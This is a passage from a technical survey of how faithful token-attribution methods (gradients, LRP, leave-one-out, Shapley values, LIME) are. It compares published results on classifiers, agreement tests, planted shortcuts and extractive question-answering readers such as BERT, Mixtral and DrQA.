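When we remove a single token, leave-one-out is exact and the Shapley values are off by up to 1 point. When we remove any combination of the four tokens, leave-one-out is off by up to 2 points and the Shapley values are still off by no more than 1. With a tolerance of 1 point, the Shapley values would count as faithful for all removals and leave-one-out would not.

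The paper defines a token's importance as the change in the logit when a trained mask replaces the token, which is a leave-one-out score. Occlusion therefore still has an advantage, because leave-one-out scores agree perfectly with single-mask tests by construction. The validity condition also rules out masking tests on ordinary GPT-style models, though not on the paper's own diffusion model, Steerling-8B.

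### Predicting the effect of a realistic edit

Token scores can be tested with counterfactuals, which are edited inputs that still read as a normal text and question. They avoid unfamiliar symbols without special training. The tester uses the scores to predict how the model will react to an edit, then runs the model to check. For example, if "born" in the question has a high score, changing the question to "Where was Marie Curie married?" should lower the model's score for "Warsaw". Developers want to know how the model will behave on other texts that people might write, and this test comes close to measuring that.

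Edits are difficult to use as a test because they add text as well as remove it. If we change one "Warsaw" to "Kraków", leave-one-out predicts no effect, since the other "Warsaw" is still there. But "Kraków" is a new rival answer, and no score for the original text could have measured its influence. We also need a rule for turning token scores into a prediction, such as expecting a new answer if the edited words hold more than half of the total score. A wrong prediction may be due to the rule rather than the scores.

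### Planting the evidence

One can also build a case in which the important tokens are known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) insert special tokens into some of a text classifier's training examples and set the labels according to those tokens. In the simplest version, a single token determines the label. In another, a token determines the label only if a second one is also present, and in a third, the label depends on the order of two tokens. They add the altered examples to the original data, so the model still has to learn the normal task.

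Before testing any scores, the researchers check that the model uses the planted tokens. The model should correctly classify almost every text that contains them, while a model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on the same texts. In the experiments, the first model's accuracy was always at least 99.7% and the second's was 50%. The planted tokens were therefore the only useful evidence for the labels in these texts.

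A good method should give the planted tokens the highest scores. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that were planted, where k is the number planted. The rank measure is the position of the lowest-ranked planted token. If two planted tokens rank first and seventh, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank measure is 7.

This test doesn't require human judgement or removing tokens, so it avoids the main objections to tests that do. Madsen and colleagues consider it the most valid of the alternatives to retraining that they reviewed, but they warn that a model may behave very differently on texts with planted tokens than on ordinary ones. The test also shows only which tokens should rank highest, not how much credit each deserves. A planted token that determines the label by itself is also easier to define as important than the evidence in a real passage, where a reader may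 combine a question word, a matching phrase and several mentions of the answer.

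## Do the three families agree with each other and with known ground truth?

The methods give different scores even for the four tokens of the Warsaw example. The table lists these scores for f = 2qc + (r1 + r2 − r1·r2), which equals 3 when all four tokens are present.

| Method | Family | Each "born" | Each "Warsaw" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | gradient | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient×input | gradient | 2 | 0 | 4 |
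| SmoothGrad, many noisy copies | gradient | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| IG, zero baseline | gradient | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| LRP, equal split | propagation | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | occlusion | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley values | occlusion | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| LIME, all 16 combinations | surrogate | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

Agreement between methods depends on how they score tokens rather than on which family they belong to. Gradient×input agrees with leave-one-out, and both score each token with all the others in place. Integrated gradients (IG) agrees with LRP and Shapley values, and all three divide a total among the tokens.

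On real models the scores differ more. Bastings and colleagues show four heat maps for one film review sentence and one BERT classifier. The word "eastwood" gets the highest score by gradient norm, the lowest by gradient×input and by LIME, and a middling one by IG. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with a sentiment could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

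### The same function, written differently

LRP's scores in the table depend on how we write the formula. The bracket r1 + r2 − r1·r2 equals 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2), so the model's score can also be written as

f = 2qc + 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)

With all tokens present, the three terms are worth 2, 1 and 0. LRP again gives each "born" 1 point. But the constant now keeps 1 point, and the last term has no relevance to pass on, so each "Warsaw" scores 0 instead of 0.5. The other methods in the table give the same scores as before because they use only the function's values or gradients.

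This violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues had already shown this for LRP by rearranging ReLU steps. Later researchers found another violation in image networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values, and dealt with it by merging that layer into the one before.

In October 2025, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* extended the objection to products, which are central to attention. Its proof uses f = x1·x2·x3 with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first. AttnLRP's rule splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors:

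| Method | x1 = 2 | x2 = 3 | x3 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP for (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP for x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The number multiplied in last gets half of the relevance, and the other two share the rest. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 under either grouping, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero. These scores add up to three times the output. Shapley values would give each input 8, and so would LRP if it treated the whole product as one step. The researchers suggest a similar possible remedy, applying the rules to larger blocks of the attention computation.

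Attention multiplies queries by keys and the result by values, but the softmax in between prevents these multiplications from being regrouped. The researchers therefore trained small attention networks without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits. Two versions shared the same weights and differed only in which multiplication came first. Both classified 85% of the images correctly. Leave-one-out and IG each gave identical scores for both versions, while AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79.

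Two networks that have learned different ways to solve a task can reasonably receive different explanations. But LRP scores can also change with the order of multiplication, which is a programmer's choice and doesn't reflect what the model learned. A trained model normally runs in one fixed form, so its LRP scores are at least repeatable.

Invariance doesn't guarantee agreement either. In the digit networks, IG's scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, and AttnLRP's had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07.

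### Leave-one-out as the reference

The same paper compares methods on a 12-layer BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, using single sentences from SST and full-length reviews from IMDB. To compute leave-one-out scores, the researchers blocked attention to one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. They then calculated the correlation between each method's scores and the leave-one-out scores, averaged over all texts.

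The table also shows the gap between the two directions of a removal test. A larger gap is better. Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers and belongs to none of the three families.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
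| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP, which passes no relevance through the attention weights, is much closer to leave-one-out than AttnLRP on SST, but hardly closer on IMDB. The researchers conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error. In their example, an attention head's logits are all large and nearly equal, so its weights are nearly uniform and a tiny change in one logit has little effect. The rule's linear approximation can therefore miss how much removing a token would change the output. But CP-LRP also drops the equal split of relevance between weights and values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

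Leave-one-out has a smaller removal gap than either version of LRP. The difference is slight on SST, but on IMDB both LRP gaps are more than twice as large. On SST, leave-one-out was the best at finding tokens the model could do without. When these were removed first, the output averaged 1.11, compared with 1.00 for CP-LRP and 0.88 for AttnLRP. It was worse at finding the tokens that supported the prediction. When those were removed first, the output averaged 0.33, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP and 0.05 for AttnLRP.

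Repeated evidence could produce this pattern. Leave-one-out scores repeated evidence near zero, so the test removes it late and the output stays high until then. Long reviews probably contain more repeated evidence, which fits the larger gap on IMDB. The removal test on IMDB also took out 16 neighbouring tokens at a time, and single-token scores may not capture their joint effect.

A low correlation with leave-one-out may therefore mean that a method is wrong, or that it credits evidence leave-one-out misses. A high correlation can also hide a disagreement. In the Warsaw example, IG gives "Warsaw" some credit and leave-one-out gives it none, yet their scores have a correlation of exactly 1. The leave-one-out scores are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the IG scores are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing the first set by 4 and adding 0.5 gives the second, and neither step affects the correlation.

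So leave-one-out is a fair reference for the effect of removing one token, but it can't show which method best finds all the evidence behind a prediction. The removal tests don't prove that LRP is best at this either, because removing tokens can give the model unfamiliar inputs.

The researchers also switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some of BERT's layers. On SST, switching layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching layers 1 to 6 raised it only to 0.29. Keeping AttnLRP in the first two layers and using CP-LRP in the rest gave a removal gap of 0.95, better than either method alone. On IMDB, switching just the last two layers improved the removal gap from 6.36 to 6.67, even though it lowered the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.25 to 0.20.

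The better version of LRP also depends on the model. Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP did clearly better on film reviews with Llama 2 7B, whereas here CP-LRP has the larger removal gap on IMDB.

### Adding and subtracting

Researchers can build a task for which they know the right scores, so that they don't have to use one method as the reference for another. In their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to add or subtract two numbers. Each network read a sequence of numbers, each in one of two input slots, and had to ignore all but the two numbers in the slot that counted. For each task, the researchers trained 50 networks and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps.

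The output is the sum or difference of two numbers, so each number's score should equal its contribution, and everything else should score zero. In subtraction, the second number's score should have a correlation of −1 with its value.

| Method | Addition: share of relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: share on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation for the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
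| Gradient×input | 100% | 98% | −0.99 |
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 25% | −0.69 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 100% | 99% | −0.99 |
| LRP, equal split | 54% | 42% | −0.29 |
| LRP, absolute | 18% | 15% | −0.23 |
| LRP, proportional | 18% | 15% | −0.08 |

Only gradient×input and LRP with the signal-take-all rule passed both tests. Subtraction is harder because the network has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Leave-one-out probably failed because it creates unfamiliar inputs. The other LRP rules send relevance into the gates, and from there it can reach numbers that played no part in the result.

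The task is easy for gradient×input because the output is linear in the two numbers and so never levels off. Gradient×input did less well when Arras and colleagues removed the most relevant words from film review sentences that their classifier had labelled correctly. They scaled the loss of accuracy so that random removal scores 0 and removal by probability-based leave-one-out, an occlusion method, scores 100. LRP with the signal-take-all rule reached 97 and gradient×input 66, while the equal split was no better than random, at −3. The scale favours occlusion, but signal-take-all came close with a single backward pass.

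In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues report the same arithmetic results and add that signal-take-all does worse when the LSTM has more memory cells. They suspect that such networks also store the numbers' values in their gates, to which this rule assigns no relevance.

They also describe a game in which an agent collects coins that count only after it has picked up a moneybag. A simplified LSTM learned to predict the final reward. In the sequence they show, the signal-take-all rule assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, because the network used the moneybag to open a gate. The equal and proportional rules did assign relevance to the moneybag. A question can play a similar role, since it determines which facts in the passage count.

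### Subjects and verbs

Researchers can also use grammar to identify in advance which word should matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", so a good method should give "keys" a high score when explaining a model's choice of "are" over "is".

Poerner and colleagues (2018) tested scoring methods on recurrent networks by checking whether the highest-scoring word was the subject or another noun with the predicted grammatical number. According to Arras and colleagues, LRP and the related method DeepLIFT did best, both with the signal-take-all rule for products. They also report that IG did worse than LRP, and that deleting a word gave worse scores than setting its embedding to zero.

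In February 2025, Arras and colleagues published a larger test with transformers, using about 29,000 examples from natural text. A grammar parser identified each verb's subject. The researchers applied the attribution methods to the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, using only examples in which the model chose the right form. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

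| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| CP-LRP | 69% | 56% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 64% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Gradient | 78% | 56% | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Gradient×input | 29% | 21% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Random scores | 8% | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

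ALTI-Logit also divides up the logit, but it uses an extra forward pass and tracks information flow between tokens only through the attention layers. The "gradient" row reports the better result from two measures of gradient size.

No method is best on every model. AttnLRP leads on Llama 3.2 and ties with the gradient on BERT base, while ALTI-Logit leads on GPT-2, followed by CP-LRP. The gradient does well on BERT base but is hardly better than random on Llama 3.2, and gradient×input is close to random on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain these differences, since the models are built from largely similar parts.

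The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking. One of the researchers' measures is the percentage of tokens scored correctly, where the subject should score above zero and every other token zero or less. Gradient×input did best on all six models, with 50% to 61%, but random scores achieved 50%. AttnLRP achieved only 33% to 41%. The researchers conclude that the measure is unsuitable because scores should not be expected to change sign outside the subject.

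Ground-truth labels can be wrong. An earlier benchmark labeled the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, but in a sentence with several clauses, that subject may belong to another verb. Correcting the labels raised ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank) on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

Like Ding and Koehn's test with verbs, this one partly tests plausibility. If a sentence contains "these" or another plural noun, the model could choose the plural verb because of that word, and a faithful method would score lower for showing this.

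### Planted tokens

Bastings and colleagues remove this doubt with their planted tokens. They tested BERT models and LSTMs with each of their three kinds of shortcut on short sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The table gives precision (the share of top-scoring tokens that were planted), averaged over all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

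| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient×input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| IG, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The simplest method scores highest on BERT by a wide margin but lowest on the LSTM, mostly because there it tends to find only one token of a planted pair. LIME is the only method in the table that averages above 0.8 on both models, but it needs many more runs.

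Settings matter as much as the choice of method. IG's average on BERT ranges from 0.36 to 0.65 depending on the baseline. With the mask baseline, it falls from 0.65 to 0.46 when the probability is explained instead of the logit. For LIME on BERT, replacing words with the unknown-word token mostly worked better than replacing them with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's fine-tuning data contains unknown words but no masks.

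With a zero baseline, IG on BERT did no better than gradient×input, even with 1,000 steps. This is probably because BERT normalises the embeddings before its first layer, so shrinking them all by the same factor hardly changes the input to that layer. The gradients along the path would then point in almost the same direction as at the real input, and averaging them would give the same ranking as gradient×input.

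Normalisation may also explain why gradient×input does poorly on transformers in both this test and the verb test, since LayerNorm flattens the slope that gradient×input measures. A gradient norm reflects the slope in all directions, which could help on BERT but doesn't explain why the gradient does so badly on Llama 3.2.

Success on a simple shortcut doesn't predict success on a harder one. With the LSTM, gradient×input always found a single planted token, but on full-length film reviews its precision fell to 0.35 when the token mattered only if another was present. Each of the study's results comes from one trained model and one run, and the study didn't test LRP or leave-one-out.

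### A broader comparison with human annotations

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared methods on three classification tasks, using a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer. Gradient-based methods did best overall, but that ranking combines several properties, and faithfulness is only one of them.

Atanasova and colleagues test whether the scores agree with words that people marked as important. They accept that such agreement need not mean that the scores explain the model's prediction, but they expect it to make explanations easier to understand. They also test whether the scores indicate the model's confidence. They measure faithfulness separately, with a removal test that masks from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%.

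Two more properties concern consistency. The first is that if two models with the same design have similar activations on a text, their token scores should also be similar. The researchers include models with random weights for contrast. The second property applies the same idea to pairs of texts processed by one model. These checks need no human labels, but they can't show that any particular score is right, since a method could be consistently wrong.

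The study thus supports gradient-based methods for a mixture of purposes. This is consistent with the weak results for gradient×input on transformers, because a method can do well on that mixture and still fail to find the tokens that determined a prediction.

### What may not carry over to question answering

None of these experiments tests question answering. Most use classifiers, which have one output per class, whereas an extractive reader has a start logit and an end logit for every token. The token whose logit we explain is therefore also part of the input. A method may give it a high score for that reason alone, and we can't measure how often this happens by testing classifiers.

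Question answering also depends on matches between the question and the passage. The arithmetic task has no such interaction, because each number contributes separately. The planted tokens that count only when another token is present resemble question answering more closely, and some methods did poorly on them. On the toxicity data with BERT, LIME's precision was 1.00 for single tokens but 0.59 for these dependent tokens.

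Text length could also matter. The short film review sentences average about 20 tokens, while a reading passage may have several hundred. Bastings and colleagues found that most methods did worse on longer texts, and the gradient norm's lowest precision on BERT, 0.87, was on full-length film reviews.

The largest model in the tests with known ground truth, Llama 3.2 3B, only had to choose between two verb forms, whereas a model writing a long answer also draws on its own earlier words.

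In the tests with known ground truth, each number, subject or planted clue has its own role and no second copy that could replace it. A passage that names Warsaw twice has no single correct set of scores, so we can't predict from a method's success on these tests how it will score the two mentions.

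## Do the methods find the tokens behind an answer extracted from a passage?

SQuAD's labels mark where each answer occurs in its passage, so researchers don't need new annotations to check whether a method's highest-scoring token falls inside the answer. Two studies of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) run this check on SQuAD v2, which also contains questions the passage doesn't answer, but both leave those questions out.

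### Hits on the answer span

Achtibat and colleagues compared LRP with gradient and occlusion methods on Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL. Both models write their answers instead of selecting a span, and the test uses only questions that they answered correctly. Flan-T5-XL usually gives the answer straight away, so the researchers explained the first token of its answer. Mixtral writes full sentences, so they located the answer's tokens within the sentence, computed a heat map for each token and added the maps together.

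Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token lies in the labelled answer. The second measure, intersection over union (IoU), compares the tokens with positive scores to the labelled tokens. It divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Mixtral: top-1 | Mixtral: IoU | Flan-T5-XL: top-1 | Flan-T5-XL: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
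| Random scores | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Gradient×input | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Attention rollout | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
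| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

AtMan is an occlusion method that weakens the attention to a token instead of removing it from the text. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout combine attention weights with gradients and belong to none of the three families.

AttnLRP has the highest top-1 accuracy on Mixtral and ties for the highest on Flan-T5-XL, but AtMan's scores overlap better with the answer on Mixtral. Gradient×input, IG and SmoothGrad have lower top-1 accuracy than AttnLRP and AtMan on both models. IG finds the answer for 68% of the questions on Mixtral but only 10% on Flan-T5-XL.

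CP-LRP almost matches AttnLRP on Flan-T5-XL but falls far behind on Mixtral. The two models differ in their feed-forward layers. Mixtral's contain gates, like Llama 2's, and a routing step that sends each token to a few of several sub-networks and weights their outputs with a softmax. When Achtibat and colleagues replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's one type of layer at a time, top-1 accuracy on Mixtral rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the attention rules, then to 0.78 with the gate rule and 0.96 with the routing rule. The routing rule therefore added almost as much accuracy as the attention rules.

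In the second study, Lee and Millan Arias tested their DynamicLRP software on RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, both fine-tuned as extractive readers that choose a start and an end token. They used about 5,800 answerable questions for each model, including those it got wrong, and compared the importance scores with both the model's own answer and the labelled one.

| Measure | RoBERTa-large | Flan-T5-large |
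|---|---|---|
| Top token in the labelled answer | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| Top token in the predicted answer | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| Top two tokens in the predicted answer | 96.2% | 94.7% |
| Top two tokens match the predicted start and end | 89.0% | 85.6% |

Lee and Millan Arias compare these results with AttnLRP's 0.94 on Flan-T5-XL, but we can learn little from this because the models differ in size and in how they answer, the first study left out wrong answers, and the two studies calculate IoU differently. Lee and Millan Arias also report no random, gradient or occlusion scores on text that could show how hard their test is.

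### Why an extractive reader makes the test easy

An extractive reader's start logit is S·T_i, the dot product of a learned start vector S and the final vector T_i at position i. When LRP propagates relevance back from the logit for the answer's first token, its first step assigns all the relevance to that token's final vector. Attention then moves some of it to other positions, but the residual connections carry part of it directly back to the token's own embedding. The token is therefore likely to receive a high score regardless of why the reader chose its position.

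A rule that needs no access to the network's inner workings would score higher than the 97.5% and 98.6% above. It gives the predicted start token a score of 1 and every other token 0, so its top token always lies in the predicted answer. But the rule only repeats the answer, so a developer couldn't use it to find out whether the reader matched "born" in the question with "born" in the passage or picked the first city it found.

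A model that generates its answer has no such pointer. The logit for "France" belongs to a position after the end of the passage, so relevance has to pass through attention to reach the word "France" in the text. A hit is more informative here because it suggests the method traced how the model copied the word. But searching the passage for the answer would also produce hits, and would not explain why the model copied that word.

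The test can also penalise good scores. In the Warsaw example, all the methods compared earlier score the two "born" tokens highest. Neither token is in the answer, so every method would have a top-1 accuracy of zero, even though we know from the formula that "born" contributes more than "Warsaw".

One of Achtibat and colleagues' heat maps shows how this might happen on a real model. Mixtral answered "France" when asked in what country Normandy is located. The passage calls Normandy "a region in France". AttnLRP scores "France" highest, which counts as a hit, while CP-LRP scores "Normandy" highest, which counts as a miss. But a reader needs "Normandy" to find the right sentence. Mixtral may also have learned from its training data that Normandy is in France, in which case it could have answered without the word "France" in the passage. The heat map alone can't settle this, but deleting "France"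 from the passage and asking again would help.

Achtibat and colleagues say the test measures plausibility. They admit that it assumes the model relies only on the labelled answer, which they call not entirely accurate but good enough to show a trend. Lee and Millan Arias call much the same measure faithfulness. Comparing scores with the predicted answer instead of the labelled one is better, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer shouldn't point to the right one, but it still doesn't check whether the model used the tokens as the scores imply.

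Llama 2 7B was the only text model on which Achtibat and colleagues ran their faithfulness tests, using film reviews and Wikipedia articles. Some methods that do well on SQuAD did badly in these tests. On film reviews, the gap between removing the least and the most relevant tokens first was −0.20 for AtMan and −0.82 for Grad-CAM, compared with −0.01 for random scores and 1.23 for IG. The models and tasks differ, so AtMan and Grad-CAM may still be faithful on SQuAD. But a method's hit rate on answers is a poor guide to how it will do in a removal test with a different model and task. The results do agree for the two versions of LRP, since AttnLRP also beat CP-LRP on both Llama 2 tasks.

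### Where the rest of the scores go

Finding out what led a model to its answer requires looking at the other tokens. In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) did this by applying IG to the smaller BERT model. They fine-tuned it on SQuAD 1.1 and on DuoRC, whose passages average about 500 words.

They computed IG separately for each of BERT's 12 layers, using the vectors entering the layer as the input, an all-zero vector as the baseline, and 50 steps along the path between them. They scored each passage word by the length of its IG vector. Among the five highest-scoring passage words, they counted how many were in the answer, how many also occurred in the question, and how many were within five words of the answer.

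| Share of the top five words | SQuAD, first layer | SQuAD, last layer | DuoRC, first layer | DuoRC, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the answer | 27.0% | 34.6% | 35.1% | 44.4% |
| Also in the question | 22.9% | 12.0% | 17.9% | 6.0% |
| Near the answer | 9.5% | 13.7% | 27.5% | 33.7% |

A one-word answer can fill only one of the five places, so the share in the answer is not as low as it looks. Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the early layers connect the question to the passage and the later layers concentrate on the answer and its surroundings. The trend is clear in the first two rows. DuoRC fits the trend less well for words near the answer, where the share falls to 15.9% in the second-last layer and then rises to 33.7% in the last.

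Only the first layer takes the token embeddings as input, so only its scores are token scores in the sense used so far. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "relegated" contains information from many other words. A drop in its score may mean that the model no longer uses the word, or that attention has moved the word's information to the position of the answer. Ramnath and colleagues' layer results therefore describe where the information is at each stage. For a developer who wants to know which words of the text mattered, the first column for each dataset is the relevant one.

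Questions that start with "how many" or "how much" gave a less expected result. The share of the passage's numbers that appeared among the top five words rose from 5.6% in the first layer to 15.5% in the last on SQuAD, and from 12.9% to 22.6% on DuoRC. For a question about how often the Broncos, an American football team, had appeared in the Super Bowl, the later layers gave high scores to "eight", the correct answer, but also to "four" and "second". BERT still gave exactly the right answer to 87% of the "how many" and "how much" questions on SQuAD.

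Ramnath and colleagues call the other numbers confusing words and leave open how BERT answers correctly despite them. Part of the puzzle may come from their scores, which are vector lengths and so have no sign. "Four" gets a high score whether it supports "eight" or competes with it. A model choosing among several numbers might compare them, and one that lowers its score for "eight" is important too. Achtibat and colleagues similarly conjecture that Flan-T5-XL was contrasting the answer "18" with other numbers in the passage, to which both versions of LRP gave positive and negative scores. Neither study tests its interpretation by changing the numbers.

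The study also doesn't test faithfulness, so its account of BERT's layers depends on IG being right. The scores are not especially plausible either, since punctuation marks make up 11% of the top five words in the first layer on SQuAD.

### Deleting the question

Some question-answering models can keep the same answer after a question loses most of its words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) using input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word and recomputes the scores for as long as the answer stays the same. They reduced questions from SQuAD, left the passages intact, and tested the reader from DrQA, an older system built on LSTMs.

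They scored words by gradient×input, with the reader's confidence in its original answer as the output. This quickly estimates the leave-one-out score, and they report that it picked the same words for removal as leaving out each word in turn. To find even shorter questions, they also tried removing words other than the lowest-scoring one and kept the five most promising versions at each step.

The questions shrank to 2.27 words on average. In one example, the passage says that Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money for his Colorado Springs experiments, and the question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the question is cut to "did", the model gives the same correct answer, and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91.

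Crowd workers' answers reached an F1 score of 80.6 out of 100 with the full questions, but only 31.7 with questions shortened by input reduction. Other workers compared two shortened questions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words removed at random, and preferred the first only 54% of the time.

One example suggests that these fragments come from the model rather than the gradient. A passage says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Gradient×input ranks "Broncos" lowest, although without it no person could tell which team the question is about. When the word is removed, the model still answers "Stanford University", and its confidence in the start of the answer rises from 0.90 to 0.92, so the low score accurately reflected the model's behaviour. Feng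 and colleagues therefore blame the model and not the method, and leave-one-out would have exposed the same fault. A human annotator would have marked "Broncos" as important, so a plausibility test would have penalised the gradient score even though it was faithful to the model.

Scores for the full question become less useful as more words are removed. Feng and colleagues recomputed leave-one-out scores as they removed words one at a time from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After they removed "contest", "advertisement" had the highest score, but it had the lowest once they removed "QuickBooks" next. A heat map for the full question could not have shown this change, because it scores the removal of each word while all the others remain. Leave-one-out gives no credit to the two mentions of Warsaw for the same reason.

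The last surviving word also fails to explain the original answer. By the sufficiency measure described earlier, "did" would be an almost perfect explanation, because the model is as confident with that word alone as with the whole question. But the model may return the Colorado Springs experiments for almost any question about that passage. Testing other single words, or an empty question, would show whether it does. Feng and colleagues compare the fragments to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misbehave, and not to explanations.

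Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to the reader's training, which included no nonsensical questions and so never taught it to give them low confidence. This is the problem of unfamiliar inputs again, but here it keeps the output high instead of lowering it. They continued training the reader with the added goal of spreading its probability over many answers for reduced questions. Its accuracy on normal questions rose from 77.4% to 78.0%, and the average reduced question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's F1 score on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6.

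The scoring method was the same before and after the extra training, so the nonsensical fragments had come at least partly from the question-answering model. The longer fragments are weaker evidence that the scores became more faithful, because the training targeted exactly the kind of input that input reduction produces. Training on randomly shortened questions didn't have this effect.

The AllenNLP toolkit of Wallace and colleagues soon made gradient methods easy to use on reading-comprehension models, and it also offers input reduction. One of its demonstrations shows a SQuAD model relying on words that the question and passage share. The toolkit's paper doesn't test whether the scores are faithful.

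### Real facts and fake facts

Another way to test scores is to add evidence that should not matter. Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019), in *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, did this with TextKBQA, a system that uses a set of facts to fill in the blank in a sentence. Some facts are sentences from the web, and others are knowledge base entries that link two names by a relation such as "directed by". The explanation methods score whole facts, not tokens.

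The researchers compared three methods. Input perturbation, a form of leave-one-out applied to facts, removed one fact and measured the relative fall in the answer's logit. LIME used 1,000 altered copies of the fact set, each keeping about half of the facts. The third method used the attention weights that the system assigned to facts in three successive rounds.

For each question, they took the facts belonging to another question and replaced the names in them with names from the first. For example, a question about who Walt Disney voiced was paired with the fake fact "eBay is the largest marketplace in the Disney." They kept the 2,661 questions that the system could not answer correctly from the fake facts alone but did answer correctly from the real and fake facts together. A method scored a hit when the fact it ranked highest was a real one.

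| Method | Top fact is real |
|---|---|
| Input perturbation | 97% |
| LIME | 85% |
| Attention, third round | 80% |
| Attention, average of all rounds | 78% |
| Attention, first round | 69% |
| Random choice | 55% |

This comes closer to a test of faithfulness than checking the answer span does, because the researchers ran the system to confirm that the fake facts were not enough. It is still lenient, because any real fact counts and random choice is right more than half of the time. For the Disney question, whose answer is Mickey, the real facts include an award for *Bambi*, and a method that chose it would be counted as right. The 97% therefore shows that input perturbation rarely chooses a fake fact, but not how often it finds the fact that the system used. LIME might do better with more copies, since the researchers didn't tune the number and a question can have up to 500 sentences as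 facts.

Sydorova and colleagues then asked annotators to use the explanations to judge which of two versions of the system was better. The versions had F1 scores of 40 and 23 on the test set. Annotators saw a question, the answer that both versions gave, and an explanation for each version. Input perturbation again did better than LIME and attention. The researchers take the matching order as support for their automatic test. The result does suggest that the explanations are useful, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, usefulness to people is weak evidence of faithfulness.

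### Which families have met on the same reader

| Study | Reader | Gradient | Propagation | Occlusion | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5-XL | yes | yes | AtMan | hits on the labelled answer |
| Lee and Millan Arias | RoBERTa-large, Flan-T5-large | no | yes | no | hits on the labelled and predicted answers |
| Ramnath and colleagues | BERT | IG | no | no | location of the top five words |
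| Feng and colleagues | DrQA | gradient×input | no | leave-one-out | whether the answer survives deletion |
| Sydorova and colleagues | TextKBQA | no | no | input perturbation | real against fake facts |

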